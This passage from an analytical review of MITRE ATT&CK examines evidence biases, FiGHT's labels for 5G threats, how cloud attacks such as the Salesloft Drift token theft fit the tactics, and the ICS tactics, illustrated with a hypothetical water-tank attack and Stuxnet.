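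The conclusion is probably broadly right for Enterprise, since the samples are large and running scripts is useful in almost any intrusion. The exact ranking is less reliable because Command and Scripting Interpreter covers many ways of running commands, and more examples will fall under a broad category than a narrow one.

The choice of source also affects the result. In Cyentia's (2023) comparison, companies that manage clients' security or respond to incidents reported two to three times as many techniques as other types of source. Cyentia also found that coverage was worst for Reconnaissance and Resource Development, because attackers do those things outside the victim's network, where the victim has no sensors. Sparse reporting of these tactics therefore doesn't mean that attackers seldom research their targets.

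Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense collected 26 months of observations from contributors and warned that they cover only events that someone detected. A technique may appear more often because attackers are using it more or because defenders have become better at detecting it.

These biases are likely to be stronger in industrial systems. Hahn and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini language model to extract 361 observables from the ICS procedure examples. An observable is a trace that a defender could look for, such as a file name or a command to a device. After correcting 103 of the records by hand, they judged that only 87 were detailed enough for a defender to build a reliable detection rule. They suggest that some victims may have lacked the equipment or skills to collect better evidence.

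More detail is missing about what attackers did to the machinery than about their steps on Windows computers, which are easier to detect and report. A malicious file on a Windows workstation leaves a familiar trace, and investigators have standard ways of sharing it. Commands to a controller may travel over a manufacturer's undocumented protocol, as they did in the Triton attack, and many monitoring products can't read them. Only 101 of the 361 observables fitted fully into STIX, the standard format for exchanging threat information, and most of those were ordinary computing traces such as files and network addresses.

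A few famous cases also account for much of the evidence. Hahn and colleagues studied Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton closely and identified 51 procedure examples. If they counted these in the same way as the 196 examples from ICS software, three pieces of malware supply about a quarter of the total. Analysts have examined these three at length because they were important, so their entries are probably more complete than those of lesser-known malware. A technique could therefore look typical of ICS attacks mainly because one of the three used it and someone recorded it.

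Finding malware also doesn't show that an attacker used every function in it. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* gives the example of Mimikatz, a password-extraction tool, on a computer where nobody can show that it ran. Its presence suggests that the intruder meant to steal credentials, but an analyst can't be sure what happened. Procedure examples for industrial malware can raise the same problem. Hahn and colleagues write that Industroyer was *capable* of making a protective relay unresponsive, which is stronger evidence of what its developers prepared for than of what the attackers achieved.

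Counts of known examples can understate how often attackers use techniques taken from research. These techniques enter the catalogue with no examples, so they start at the bottom of any ranking based on those counts, whether attackers ignore them or use them without getting caught.

For ICS, I would trust the catalogue on whether attackers have used a technique at least once, but put little weight on percentages. A single well-documented attack shows that somebody had the motive and the skill, but not that the next attacker will do the same. This weakens Sarai and Vlajic's ranking more than their advice to divide networks into separate segments and monitor the traffic, because those measures would help against many techniques besides the five most common.

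### Arguments over unobserved techniques

The best reason to list techniques that nobody has seen in an attack is that some defenders have to prepare before an attack happens. Srinivasan and Karimi note that industrial systems typically contain equipment that stays in place for 10 to 20 years, and that operators do not routinely install security updates because doing so can interrupt the process. An engineer who chooses a controller today has to think about attacks that may first appear long after it is installed. If the catalogue leaves out a feasible attack until a victim reports it, the warning may come too late to affect the design.

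A lack of public reports about a technique is poor evidence that attackers are not using it. Research can fill some of the gaps. Hahn and colleagues describe how López-Morales and colleagues created the ICS2 Matrix by extending ATT&CK with attack techniques from 17 years of research on PLC security.

However, every entry gives defenders more work. Strom and colleagues say that covering every ATT&CK technique is unrealistic, and that the catalogue was never meant as a checklist. Even some observed techniques are poor triggers for alerts. Attackers use a standard Windows command to look up a computer's network settings, but administrators use the same command to fix connections, so an alert for every use would overwhelm analysts. Including unobserved techniques would add to their workload.

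Including techniques that haven't been seen in real attacks also leaves no obvious place to stop. Observed attacks are limited to what attackers have found worth the effort, while the number of things that might work on some device is practically endless. Researchers may choose a subject because it is novel or because they have access to a particular device, and these reasons may have little to do with what an attacker would want.

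I find the case for including unobserved techniques convincing for industrial equipment and telephone networks, where replacing a bad design is slow and expensive. It is weaker for Windows, where there are many attack reports and defenders can change their monitoring quickly. Most of the harm comes from mixing observed and unobserved techniques without labeling them. If each entry were labeled, an engineer could read the full list and a busy security team could start with the observed techniques.

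### FiGHT's labels

MITRE has done this for 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks in wide use. FiGHT (Five-G Hierarchy of Threats) is a separate model that MITRE first published in September 2022. Radle, Arnoth and colleagues (2023), in *MITRE FiGHT*, explain that full 5G networks were still new and that little was public about attacks on them. Under ATT&CK's usual standard of evidence, MITRE would have had little to publish.

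MITRE's *FiGHT* (2022) labels each technique as theoretical, proof of concept or observed. A technique is observed if there is evidence from real attacks, including accounts that trusted sources give in confidence. It is a proof of concept if researchers have made it work in a laboratory, and theoretical if experts consider it possible but nobody has demonstrated it. Only a minority of techniques were labelled observed at launch, as Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out FiGHT to Protect 5G Networks* also reported.

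Radle and colleagues describe several ways of finding theoretical techniques. MITRE's experts take existing ATT&CK techniques and ask whether they would work in a 5G network, which uses many of the same computing platforms as a large company. They read the technical standards for weak points, including security features that operators may leave out. They also draw up a model network, choose something an attacker might want and work backwards to a possible way in. One result is an attack on the tokens that parts of the network use to prove their identity to each other. If an operator has implemented the tokens badly or not at all, an intruder might be able to read customers' data from the central database while mostly following the standard's procedures.

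FiGHT also separates procedure examples, which mean the same as in ATT&CK, from "implementation examples", which describe how a technique could work or how researchers made it work in a laboratory. This keeps successful experiments from being mistaken for attacks. FiGHT links known groups to its own techniques with the words "could use", whereas the corresponding wording for ATT&CK is "uses".

FiGHT's labels differ somewhat from ATT&CK's four grades. FiGHT divides what ATT&CK would call unreported into attacks that work in a laboratory and attacks that are only theoretical. This distinction is helpful because an experiment can show that an attack works, although not that any attacker would use it. FiGHT has no equivalent of the underreported grade, which covers techniques that attackers are probably using but that nobody can properly document.

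Radle and colleagues expect operators to use FiGHT mainly to look for gaps in their defences until more attacks come to light. They suggest that rules for detecting suspicious behaviour may be more useful for techniques that have been observed in real attacks or proven in a laboratory. Red teams can test the theoretical techniques, and a successful test would be a reason to change that technique's label.

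In an interview with MITRE, Amanda Toman, who directed 5G work at the US Department of Defense, gave the example of a warehouse run over a 5G network. The department has to decide which protections to pay for first, with little public information about threats. Theoretical techniques are useful for that decision, provided the buyer knows they are theoretical. MITRE was less careful in its launch announcement than in its labels, calling FiGHT a model of "observed adversary behaviors" although most of its techniques had not been observed.

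## Fitting cloud attacks into the existing tactics

MITRE's first cloud release, on 24 October 2019, had 36 new or updated techniques and no new tactics. Most of the people and organisations MITRE consulted considered the cloud an extension of the company network, so MITRE put the techniques under Enterprise's existing tactics. Because few cloud incidents were public, it checked the techniques with companies that had private data on cloud breaches, according to Route Fifty's *MITRE updates ATT&CK for the cloud*. Blake Strom of MITRE told the publication that the 36 were a "drop in the bucket" and that he expected more by the following spring.

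The new techniques were added to Enterprise, which Strom thought would make them straightforward to adopt for government agencies already using ATT&CK, provided their cloud systems produced the right data. It also meant that definitions written for Windows networks had to cover attackers who might never access a machine the victim owned.

### What carried over and what had to stretch

Most of the goals in ATT&CK needed no change, because an intruder in a cloud account still wants to stay there, find out what it contains and copy anything valuable. Many of the methods also carried over.

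In *MITRE ATT&CK for Cloud*, Nuth (2026) recommends that cloud defenders watch for 28 techniques and sub-techniques. Half of them don't have "cloud" in their names, and apart from a few that concern containers or access tokens, these apply just as well to an office network. Another seven are cloud versions of a general technique, such as Cloud Account under Create Account. Only the remaining seven are separate cloud techniques, such as Transfer Data to Cloud Account, in which the attacker copies data to their own account with a cloud provider. Nuth chose the techniques for their value in detection, so the list is only a rough guide to the catalogue, but it suggests that a separate cloud domain would have repeated a lot of Enterprise.

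Attackers on Windows networks mostly wanted passwords and hashes, but Credential Access now had to cover other credentials too. The 2019 release added browser cookies, which let a website recognise someone who has already signed in, and application access tokens, such as those issued under OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf. The person approves the connection once, and the application receives a token instead of the password.

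ATT&CK treats stealing a token and using it as separate techniques, as it does with Windows passwords. The theft is called Steal Application Access Token and falls under Credential Access. Nuth lists the later use, called Application Access Token, under Lateral Movement.

Lateral Movement needed a larger change. On a Windows network it means getting from one computer to another, but in the cloud there may be no second computer. An intruder can use stolen tokens from one laptop to open a company's email and then its file storage. MITRE reasoned that web applications had become the new perimeter, the boundary an intruder has to cross, so it expanded the tactic to cover access to cloud systems and services.

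The official definition of lateral movement hardly changed. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* still refers to entering and controlling "remote systems on a network". Y-Security's *TA0008 Lateral Movement*, a copy of the tactic page, dates the last revision to 19 July 2019, three months before the cloud release. A 2026 copy from Glexia differs mainly in joining two sentences. MITRE seems to have widened the tactic by adding techniques to it rather than by rewriting the definition.

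ATT&CK's definition of lateral movement mentions pivoting through "multiple systems and accounts", which could include moving from one cloud account to another. The word "control" in the definition fits cloud attacks less easily, because someone with a token for an online email service can read a person's messages without controlling the service.

### The missing columns

In version 19, MITRE listed techniques for the Office Suite platform under 12 of Enterprise's 15 tactics. For Identity Provider, MITRE used only 9. The IaaS figures below come from an earlier edition by MITRE, when Stealth and Defense Impairment were still a single tactic, Defense Evasion:

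| Tactic | IaaS | Office Suite | Identity Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | – | – | – |
| Resource Development | – | – | – |
| Initial Access | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Execution | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Persistence | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Privilege Escalation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stealth / Defense Impairment | 9 (combined) | 4 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Credential Access | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Discovery | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Lateral Movement | 2 | 3 | 1 |
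| Collection | 4 | 4 | – |
| Command and Control | – | – | – |
| Exfiltration | 2 | 3 | – |
| Impact | 9 | 3 | – |

Reconnaissance and Resource Development are missing because MITRE lists them under its PRE platform, which is left out of views limited to particular systems. Attackers can still prepare on the same cloud service they plan to steal from. According to MITRE, the attackers in a campaign of fraudulent phone calls to Salesforce customers, which began in October 2024, opened Salesforce trial accounts and registered malicious applications there. The future victims could not see this activity, though Salesforce might have been able to.

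Command and Control covers the ways an attacker communicates with compromised machines. It is probably absent from the cloud tactics because cloud intruders can give instructions through the provider's own interface, just as a customer does. If they put malware on a rented virtual machine, they may need a separate channel to reach it, but that channel falls under the Windows or Linux platform.

Attacks on cloud services can still involve Command and Control. MITRE's record of the phone-call campaign includes the Command and Control techniques Proxy and Multi-hop Proxy, because the attackers disguised where their calls and downloads came from. An analyst who looked only at the cloud matrices would miss both techniques.

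Identity Provider also lacks Collection, Exfiltration and Impact. An identity provider mainly holds accounts and sign-in settings, which an intruder usually wants to use to reach documents or money kept elsewhere. The case for leaving out Impact is weaker, because an attacker who used the identity provider to lock out every employee would do serious harm without reaching any other system.

### From product names to general platforms

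MITRE based its first list of cloud platforms on contributors' suggestions and reported incidents, and said that it would revise the list as needed. It has done so twice:

| October 2019 | April 2021 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Azure, Google Cloud Platform | IaaS | IaaS |
| SaaS | SaaS | SaaS |
| Azure AD | Azure AD | Identity Provider |
| Office 365 | Office 365, Google Workspace | Office Suite |

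The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK for Cloud* project consolidated the infrastructure platforms. It also reworked the cloud data sources, which describe what a defender can monitor, to match those in the rest of Enterprise.

*MITRE ATT&CK Roadmap* (Lusty, 2025) gives two reasons for the second revision. Azure AD was only one of several identity services, alongside Okta, Ping Identity, JumpCloud and OneLogin, and Office 365 was roughly equivalent to Google Workspace. Under the old list, a company that used Okta had to read techniques written for Azure AD as if they described Okta, or use the general SaaS platform instead. General names also last longer than product names such as Azure AD, which Microsoft has since renamed Entra ID.

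The main loss is that users can no longer filter by product. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Data Sources — Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows the two general names replacing the three product names in the platform field of the user account data source. A program that searched this field for "Azure AD" would find nothing after the change. Product names can still appear in descriptions of attacks, as Salesforce and Okta do in MITRE's record of the phone-call campaign, but they are harder for software to sort there.

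General platforms can also make the evidence look broader than it is. If attackers have used a technique only against Microsoft's identity service, the label "Identity Provider" suggests that Okta's customers face it too. That may well be true, but it is the kind of inference MITRE later avoided with ESXi.

Defenders still need product details to detect an attack. An intruder who turns off logging has the same aim on Amazon's cloud as on Microsoft's, but the evidence appears in CloudTrail on Amazon's and in the Azure activity log on Microsoft's. A security team has to work out where to look or find this in the detection advice.

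The new categories also overlap. MITRE describes office suites and identity providers as types of SaaS platform, so an analyst may have to decide whether an attack on an online document belongs under SaaS, Office Suite or both. The 2019 list had the same problem because it listed Office 365 separately from SaaS.

On balance the change was an improvement, because MITRE can put product details back into examples and detection advice.

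### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

A large theft in August 2025 shows how well the tactics fit an attack that took place almost entirely in the cloud. It involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens that gave access to many companies' data.

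Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing and managing source code. The attacker later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens, according to a Salesloft statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. When CyberScoop covered the statement, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

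From 8 to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from Salesforce, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI*, 2025). The attacker also used tokens for another Drift connection to access a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts.

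One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce records on 12 August, using a credential for the Drift connection, and listed the types of data stored there. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare handled support cases, counted records and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. They returned on 16 August to count the cases. The next day they switched to a different server, exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

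The two companies' accounts fit the version 20 tactics roughly as follows:

| Tactic | At Salesloft | At Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Not public | Tested a Cloudflare customer's token on 9 August, without success |
| Resource Development | Not public | Arguably, the earlier theft of the tokens from Drift |
| Initial Access | Entered the GitHub account | Logged in through the Drift connection |
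| Execution | Set up GitHub workflows, purpose not public | Sent queries and an export job to Salesforce |
| Persistence | Added a guest user | No separate step; the credential kept working |
| Privilege Escalation | Not public | No separate step reported |
| Stealth | Not public | Deleted the export job |
| Defense Impairment | Not public | None reported |
| Credential Access | Took customers' OAuth tokens | Obtained support cases containing API tokens |
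| Discovery | Explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems | Listed data types and counted records |
| Lateral Movement | Reached Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud | Arguably, the login from the Drift connection |
| Collection | Downloaded source code repositories | Exported the text of support cases |
| Command and Control | Not public | None needed beyond Salesforce's own interface |
| Exfiltration | Took the tokens and downloaded files | The same export |
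| Impact | None reported | None reported |

The login to Cloudflare's records is the hardest step to assign to a tactic. Cloudflare would naturally call it Initial Access, because the attacker was entering its Salesforce records for the first time. The attacker already had access to Drift's systems and was moving from one service to the next, which resembles Lateral Movement. ATT&CK normally takes the attacker's perspective, but it defines Lateral Movement as moving "through your environment", and here the two environments belonged to different companies.

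Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) puts the use of stolen Salesloft tokens under Initial Access but labels it Steal Application Access Token, a technique ATT&CK classes as Credential Access. The tactic fits what happened to Salesloft's customers, since the attacker got in with the tokens, but the label describes the theft at Salesloft. A researcher who combined reports from Salesloft and its customers could easily count one theft twice or put the same event under different tactics.

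Persistence has a similar difficulty. In the phone-call campaign, attackers persuaded employees to approve a new malicious application, a clear example of the technique Cloud Application Integration. Microsoft also lists that technique for its wider group of Salesforce thefts. In the Drift case, however, customers had approved the application themselves before the attack. Until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, the attacker could return without adding anything.

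The goal of the Discovery tactic applies to cloud attacks, but its technique names are awkward. MITRE recorded the phone-call campaign's searches of Salesforce as File and Directory Discovery, although customer records in an online database are neither files nor directories. Cloudflare called the equivalent activity "reconnaissance", in the ordinary sense of the word, but ATT&CK's Reconnaissance tactic doesn't apply because the attacker was already inside.

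The Execution tactic also fits only loosely. The traffic Cloudflare recorded suggests that the attacker ran Python scripts, probably on rented servers, and sent requests to Salesforce from there. No report describes malicious code running on Cloudflare's machines. Salesforce carried out the queries and the export, but these are normal functions of the service.

Collection and Exfiltration are hard to separate here because one export job did both. Microsoft's list of alerts for Salesforce also combines them, under "Collection / Exfiltration". The distinction is still useful when an intruder gathers files on one machine before sending them elsewhere, but it helps defenders little when the intruder exports data directly from an online service.

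Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker's main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. This fits the Credential Access tactic by purpose, but the search happened after the data had left Salesforce, so the victims could not monitor it. Cloudflare had to search its own copy of the stolen text to see what the attacker might find. It found 104 of its API tokens, which let programs use its services, and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious activity linked to them.

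Deleting the export job fits the new Stealth tactic well. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* distinguishes Stealth (avoiding detection) from Defense Impairment (disabling or breaking defences). The attacker removed an obvious record but left the logs intact, and Cloudflare used the remaining evidence to reconstruct the theft.

The attacker's legitimate access probably hid the theft more than the deletion did. Microsoft found that similar thefts through the software companies Gainsight in November 2025 and Klue in June 2026 also relied on trusted connections to Salesforce, and that such activity often looked like normal use. Alerts based on suspicious sign-ins did little to help defenders. Cloudflare began its response only on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it that someone had abused the connection.

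## Adding new tactics for attacks on industrial processes

The attacker who used Drift's tokens wanted credentials and customer records, and Enterprise has separate tactics for finding, collecting and exfiltrating them. An attacker who wants a water tank to overflow may take no data, and instead change one number in a controller so that a pump runs for too long. The nearest Enterprise technique is probably Data Manipulation, which MITRE lists under Impact and describes as a way to affect business processes or decisions. An analyst could use it to classify the changed number, but not the overflow or an alarm that failed to sound.

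Secrecy also matters less in a plant than in an office. Srinivasan and Karimi write that office security puts confidentiality first, followed by integrity and availability. Industrial operators care most about availability, safety and reliability, and least about confidentiality. MITRE engineer Otis Alexander said at the launch of the ICS domain that attackers may try to interrupt an essential service or physically damage equipment. WaterISAC's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon* (2020) also lists injury and death among the attacker goals behind the new matrix.

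An attack on a physical process usually takes time and can be countered while it is under way, whereas the theft of a file can't be undone once the file is copied. An attacker who sets a pump running has to keep the process going wrong despite alarms, automatic shutdowns and operators' attempts to correct it. Because disturbing the process and defeating its protection are separate tasks, MITRE created a tactic for each.

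MITRE began work on the matrix in 2017, according to Dragos' *A Closer Look at MITRE ATT&CK for ICS*. Dragos, which contributed to the project, notes that the matrix is meant to work equally well for electricity, oil and gas, and manufacturing, although each has its own characteristics.

### The levels of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which sorts them by how close they are to the physical process. The middle column of this table follows Srinivasan and Karimi, and the last applies their descriptions to a water tank:

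| Level | What it contains | Example at a water tank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Company-wide office systems | Head office email |
| 4 | Business systems for one site | Delivery schedules |
| 3 | Systems that manage the whole site, including engineering workstations | The computer on which engineers write the pump's program |
| 2 | Local supervision, including HMIs | The screen that shows the water level |
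| 1 | Controllers, including safety controllers | The PLC that runs the pump |
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves and the process itself | The level sensor, the pump and the water |

A well-designed site also has a buffer network between levels 3 and 4, so that office and industrial systems never communicate directly.

The ICS matrix concentrates on levels 0 to 2, but a device's level indicates what it does and doesn't determine which techniques work on it. Mc Cabe and Houmb (2026), in *Enhancing the MITRE ATT&CK Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, interviewed four security professionals, three of them from Norwegian energy companies. Several pointed out that ordinary office operating systems run as far down as level 1. One interviewee worked with level 2 devices, for which the ICS matrix should have been ideal, but used only the Enterprise matrix because most of the equipment ran Windows.

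### What MITRE kept and left out

Nine of Enterprise's 15 tactics have the same names in the ICS matrix. This comparison uses the definitions that MITRE gives for Enterprise and ICS:

| Enterprise | ICS | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | – | Absent |
| Resource Development | – | Absent |
| Initial Access | Initial Access | Kept |
| Execution | Execution | Also covers unauthorised changes to functions, parameters and data |
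| Persistence | Persistence | Kept |
| Privilege Escalation | Privilege Escalation | Kept |
| Stealth; Defense Impairment | Evasion | One tactic instead of two |
| Credential Access | – | Absent |
| Discovery | Discovery | Kept, with more emphasis on identifying targets |
| Lateral Movement | Lateral Movement | Kept |
| Collection | Collection | Also covers knowledge of how the plant works |
| Command and Control | Command and Control | Also covers controllers |
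| Exfiltration | – | Absent |
| Impact | Impact | Redefined |
| – | Inhibit Response Function | New |
| – | Impair Process Control | New |

Some of these differences come from changes MITRE made only to Enterprise and have little to do with industry. MITRE merged PRE-ATT&CK into Enterprise and later split Enterprise's Defense Evasion tactic.

The absence of Credential Access is more surprising, because attackers do use passwords to get into plants. They probably steal most of them from Windows computers, and Enterprise already covers that theft. They may not need to steal passwords for industrial devices, because these can be factory defaults or permanently built in by the manufacturer. MITRE covers both cases with an ICS technique called Insecure Credentials.

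ICS also includes Change Credential, a technique in which the attacker sets a new password to lock out the people trying to regain control. According to MITRE, recovery may require a factory reset or new hardware. Enterprise has a similar technique under Impact, but in ICS it belongs to Inhibit Response Function because it stops those people from responding.

The matrix still covers data theft, although it has no Exfiltration tactic. MITRE includes Theft of Operational Information under Impact, for attackers who want design documents or schedules for their own gain or to prepare a later attack. Its example is the Bowman Dam in New York State. Srinivasan and Karimi report that the intruder there in 2013 could read the status of the sluice gate, which was offline for maintenance. Under Enterprise's tactics this would be a minor theft of data, but people downstream have more reason to worry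 about what the intruder could have done with a working gate.

### A different kind of Impact

Enterprise's Impact tactic covers harm to systems and data, and its techniques include encrypting files, wiping disks, defacing websites and stealing money. For ICS, MITRE extended the definition to the surrounding environment and wrote a different set of techniques, of which there were 12 in December 2025. Half of them describe what happens to the operators' view of the process or their control over it:

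| | Temporary interruption | Lasting loss | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Denial of View | Loss of View | Manipulation of View |
| Control | Denial of Control | Loss of Control | Manipulation of Control |

A denial of view or control ends when the attacker stops interfering, but a loss persists. After a loss of view, someone has to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand. After a loss of control, operators still can't issue commands.

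Srinivasan and Karimi list incidents that seem to fit the milder category. In 2003 the Slammer worm made a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant unavailable for five hours, which was a denial of view. In 2022 an attack on the office systems of Deutsche Windtechnik, a maintenance company, left it without remote control of 2,000 wind turbines for a day, which was a denial of control. A process can keep running during such an interruption, but not necessarily in the state its operators want.

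The Loss of Protection technique applies to functions that limit the effects of faults, for instance by disconnecting a machine before it burns out. Loss of Safety applies to safety instrumented systems. The remaining techniques are Damage to Property, Loss of Availability, Loss of Productivity and Revenue, and Theft of Operational Information.

Several of these are consequences of an attack rather than things an attacker does. MITRE concedes that some, including Damage to Property, are not necessarily detectable in themselves, though defenders may detect the behaviour that leads to them. They therefore differ from the usual idea of a technique as an action that leaves a trace. Listing them helps explain to a plant manager why an intrusion matters, but a security team can't write an alert for a consequence such as lost revenue.

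### The two invented tactics

An attacker using Inhibit Response Function wants to stop a plant's safeguards from reacting to "a failure, hazard, or unsafe state". These safeguards include safety systems, protective devices, quality checks and operators. MITRE lists 13 techniques under this tactic in version 20.

Alarm Suppression is the simplest of these techniques. According to MITRE's *Alarm Suppression*, an attacker may prevent an alarm from being raised or prevent anyone from responding to it. The method depends on the alarm, which may be a network message, an electrical signal or a bit in a controller's memory. The attacker can leave the rest of the reporting system working, so an operator may see normal traffic from a device that can no longer give a warning.

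Another technique, Activate Firmware Update Mode, misuses a maintenance feature. A protective relay, which disconnects electrical equipment when it detects a fault, may stop monitoring while it waits for new firmware. An attacker can keep the relay in this state by activating update mode and never supplying the firmware.

Impair Process Control covers attempts to manipulate, disable or damage the process itself. MITRE's *Impair Process Control* (2018) listed four techniques in August 2026. The number is probably still four, because MITRE's notes for version 20 mention new ICS techniques only for execution and command and control. Studies from before April 2026 give different counts for both tactics because MITRE regrouped several techniques under broader ones that month.

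With Modify Parameter, the attacker changes a value that a device uses, such as how many seconds a motor should run. Unauthorized Message covers false commands to equipment and false reports from it. In Brute Force I/O, the attacker repeatedly changes the values at a controller's inputs and outputs. This can disrupt a process even if the attacker doesn't know which value matters, because they can try a range of values.

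The fourth technique, Modify Firmware, also belongs to Inhibit Response Function and Persistence. New firmware could make a controller run a pump incorrectly, ignore a high water level, or let the attacker back in after a restart. An analyst therefore has to know what the attacker intended the firmware to do before choosing a tactic.

Inhibit Response Function has more techniques partly because it contains several that Enterprise treats as Impact. Data Destruction and Service Stop are under Impact in Enterprise and under Inhibit Response Function in ICS. The same is true of denial of service and shutting down a machine, which have close equivalents in both matrices. When an attacker crashes a company's web server, the crash itself is normally the harm, but the harm from crashing a protective relay may come later, when a fault occurs and the relay doesn't react.

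The two tactics are easy to confuse. One sentence on MITRE's own page for Impact mentions Impair Process Control twice, but the second mention is about hindering "safeguards and alarms", which Inhibit Response Function covers.

### An attack on a water tank

For example, suppose a tank 10 m high holds 6 m of water, and a pump is raising the level by 0.1 m a minute. A controller normally stops the pump before the water reaches 8 m. If it fails to, an alarm sounds at 8 m so that an operator can intervene, and at 9 m a separate safety controller automatically shuts off the pump.

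If the pump keeps running, the level after *t* minutes is 6 + 0.1*t* metres:

| Time | Level | What should happen | Time left before overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 6 m | The tank fills normally | 40 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 8 m | The alarm sounds | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 9 m | The safety controller trips the pump | 10 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 10 m | The tank overflows | None |

Suppose an attacker raises the level at which the ordinary controller stops the pump to above the top of the tank. In ATT&CK, this technique is Modify Parameter, which falls under the tactic Impair Process Control. The attacker has disturbed the process, but both safeguards can still prevent an overflow.

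The attacker then silences the alarm and disables the automatic trip. Both acts fall under the tactic Inhibit Response Function. They don't add water to the tank, but they disable the safeguards against an overflow. The overflow 40 minutes later falls under Impact, with Damage to Property as the technique if the water ruins anything.

The outcome depends on which safeguards the attacker has missed:

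| Safeguards still working | What follows |
|---|---|
| Alarm and trip | Operators have 10 minutes to stop the pump before the trip does it for them |
| Alarm only | Operators have 20 minutes to stop the pump before the tank overflows |
| Trip only | The pump stops at 9 m, without an earlier warning |
| Neither | The tank overflows after 40 minutes |

Even the first three outcomes may involve some impact, because an unexpected stop interrupts the water supply. An alarm is useful only if the operator can act on it. If the attacker blocks the operator's command to stop the pump, the alarm sounds for 20 minutes while the water rises. Blocking that command, which MITRE calls Block Operational Technology Message, is another form of inhibition.

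With the trip disabled, an attacker could move the alarm from 8 m to 9.9 m instead of silencing it, which would leave the operator one minute to react. MITRE calls this Modify Alarm Settings. The attacker could also weaken the safeguard through impairment alone, by leaving the alarm unchanged and doubling the rate of filling. The alarm would still sound at 8 m, but the tank would overflow 10 minutes later instead of 20.

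If the attacker disables the alarm and the trip but leaves the pump alone, the tank keeps filling and emptying normally. The plant could run like this for months until an ordinary fault, such as a stuck switch, caused an overflow.

The division is less clear when the attacker interferes with the level readings. Blocking them is inhibition, because the control room no longer receives the information that would make someone act. Sending false readings of 6 m comes under Unauthorized Message, a technique of Impair Process Control. Yet false readings are more effective at keeping an operator from acting, since an operator can at least notice that a reading is missing and suspect a problem.

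How hard it is to do both jobs depends on the plant's design. Srinivasan and Karimi describe four ways of arranging ordinary control and safety:

| Arrangement | Connection between control and safety |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate controllers on physically separate networks |
| Interfaced | Separate controllers and networks, usually with a simple data link |
| Integrated | Separate controllers on a shared network |
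| Common | One controller and one engineering workstation for both |

In the first arrangement, an attacker who controls the pump still cannot reach the trip. In the last, breaking into one controller may allow both impairment and inhibition. The first two arrangements are becoming less common because plants want their systems to exchange data, and equipment from different manufacturers is difficult to connect. The shared designs cost less, but they remove some of the independence that makes a safeguard useful.

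Investigators may also struggle to infer the attacker's actions from the flood. The plant's records would show a running pump and a rising level, as they would after a mechanical fault. Similarly, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* that a change in a valve's state does not prove that anyone sent an unauthorised command.

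One study combined a language model with a digital twin, a software copy of a plant that tracks its state. The system found about 63% of the recorded attack episodes in a water-treatment dataset, with or without information from the twin. The twin reduced false identifications by about a third, but the improvement was not statistically significant and did not carry over to two other datasets. For now, analysts will usually need evidence from the network or the controller, as well as from the process, to determine how someone impaired the process.

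### Stuxnet

MITRE's *Stuxnet* (2020) describes Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, as the first publicly reported malware to target industrial control devices specifically. It entered Iran's Natanz nuclear plant on a USB device and ruined up to 10% of the 9,000 centrifuges there, according to Srinivasan and Karimi.

*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes Stuxnet's final aim as changing the code on PLCs so that the equipment behaved as the attackers intended, and hiding the changes from the people operating it. Changing the code falls under Impair Process Control. Hiding the changes falls at least partly under Inhibit Response Function, because operators who see normal readings have no reason to stop the machines, and MITRE's definition includes operator intervention among the safeguards. The broken centrifuges are classed as Damage to Property.

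The two tactics describe Stuxnet's goals well, but its techniques are harder to separate. To hide what was happening, the attackers had to conceal altered code and show operators false readings. Concealing the code fits Rootkit, which MITRE puts under Inhibit Response Function. Falliere and colleagues call Stuxnet's version the first rootkit for a PLC. Sending false readings fits Unauthorized Message, under Impair Process Control, while the effect on what operators saw is Manipulation of View, under Impact.

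MITRE's *Manipulate I/O Image* (2020) gives a more complex example. A PLC works in a repeating cycle. It copies the state of all its inputs into a table in memory, runs its program using those values, stores the results in a second table called the output image, and then passes them to the equipment. One of Stuxnet's routines intercepts an output and prevents it from being written to the output image.

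The plant's own program can therefore keep calculating sensible instructions that have no effect. MITRE files the technique under Inhibit Response Function, which makes sense if the lost instructions would have corrected a dangerous condition. If they were routine instructions for running the machine, losing them would look more like Impair Process Control. The same PLC program may produce both kinds of instruction.

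### Triton

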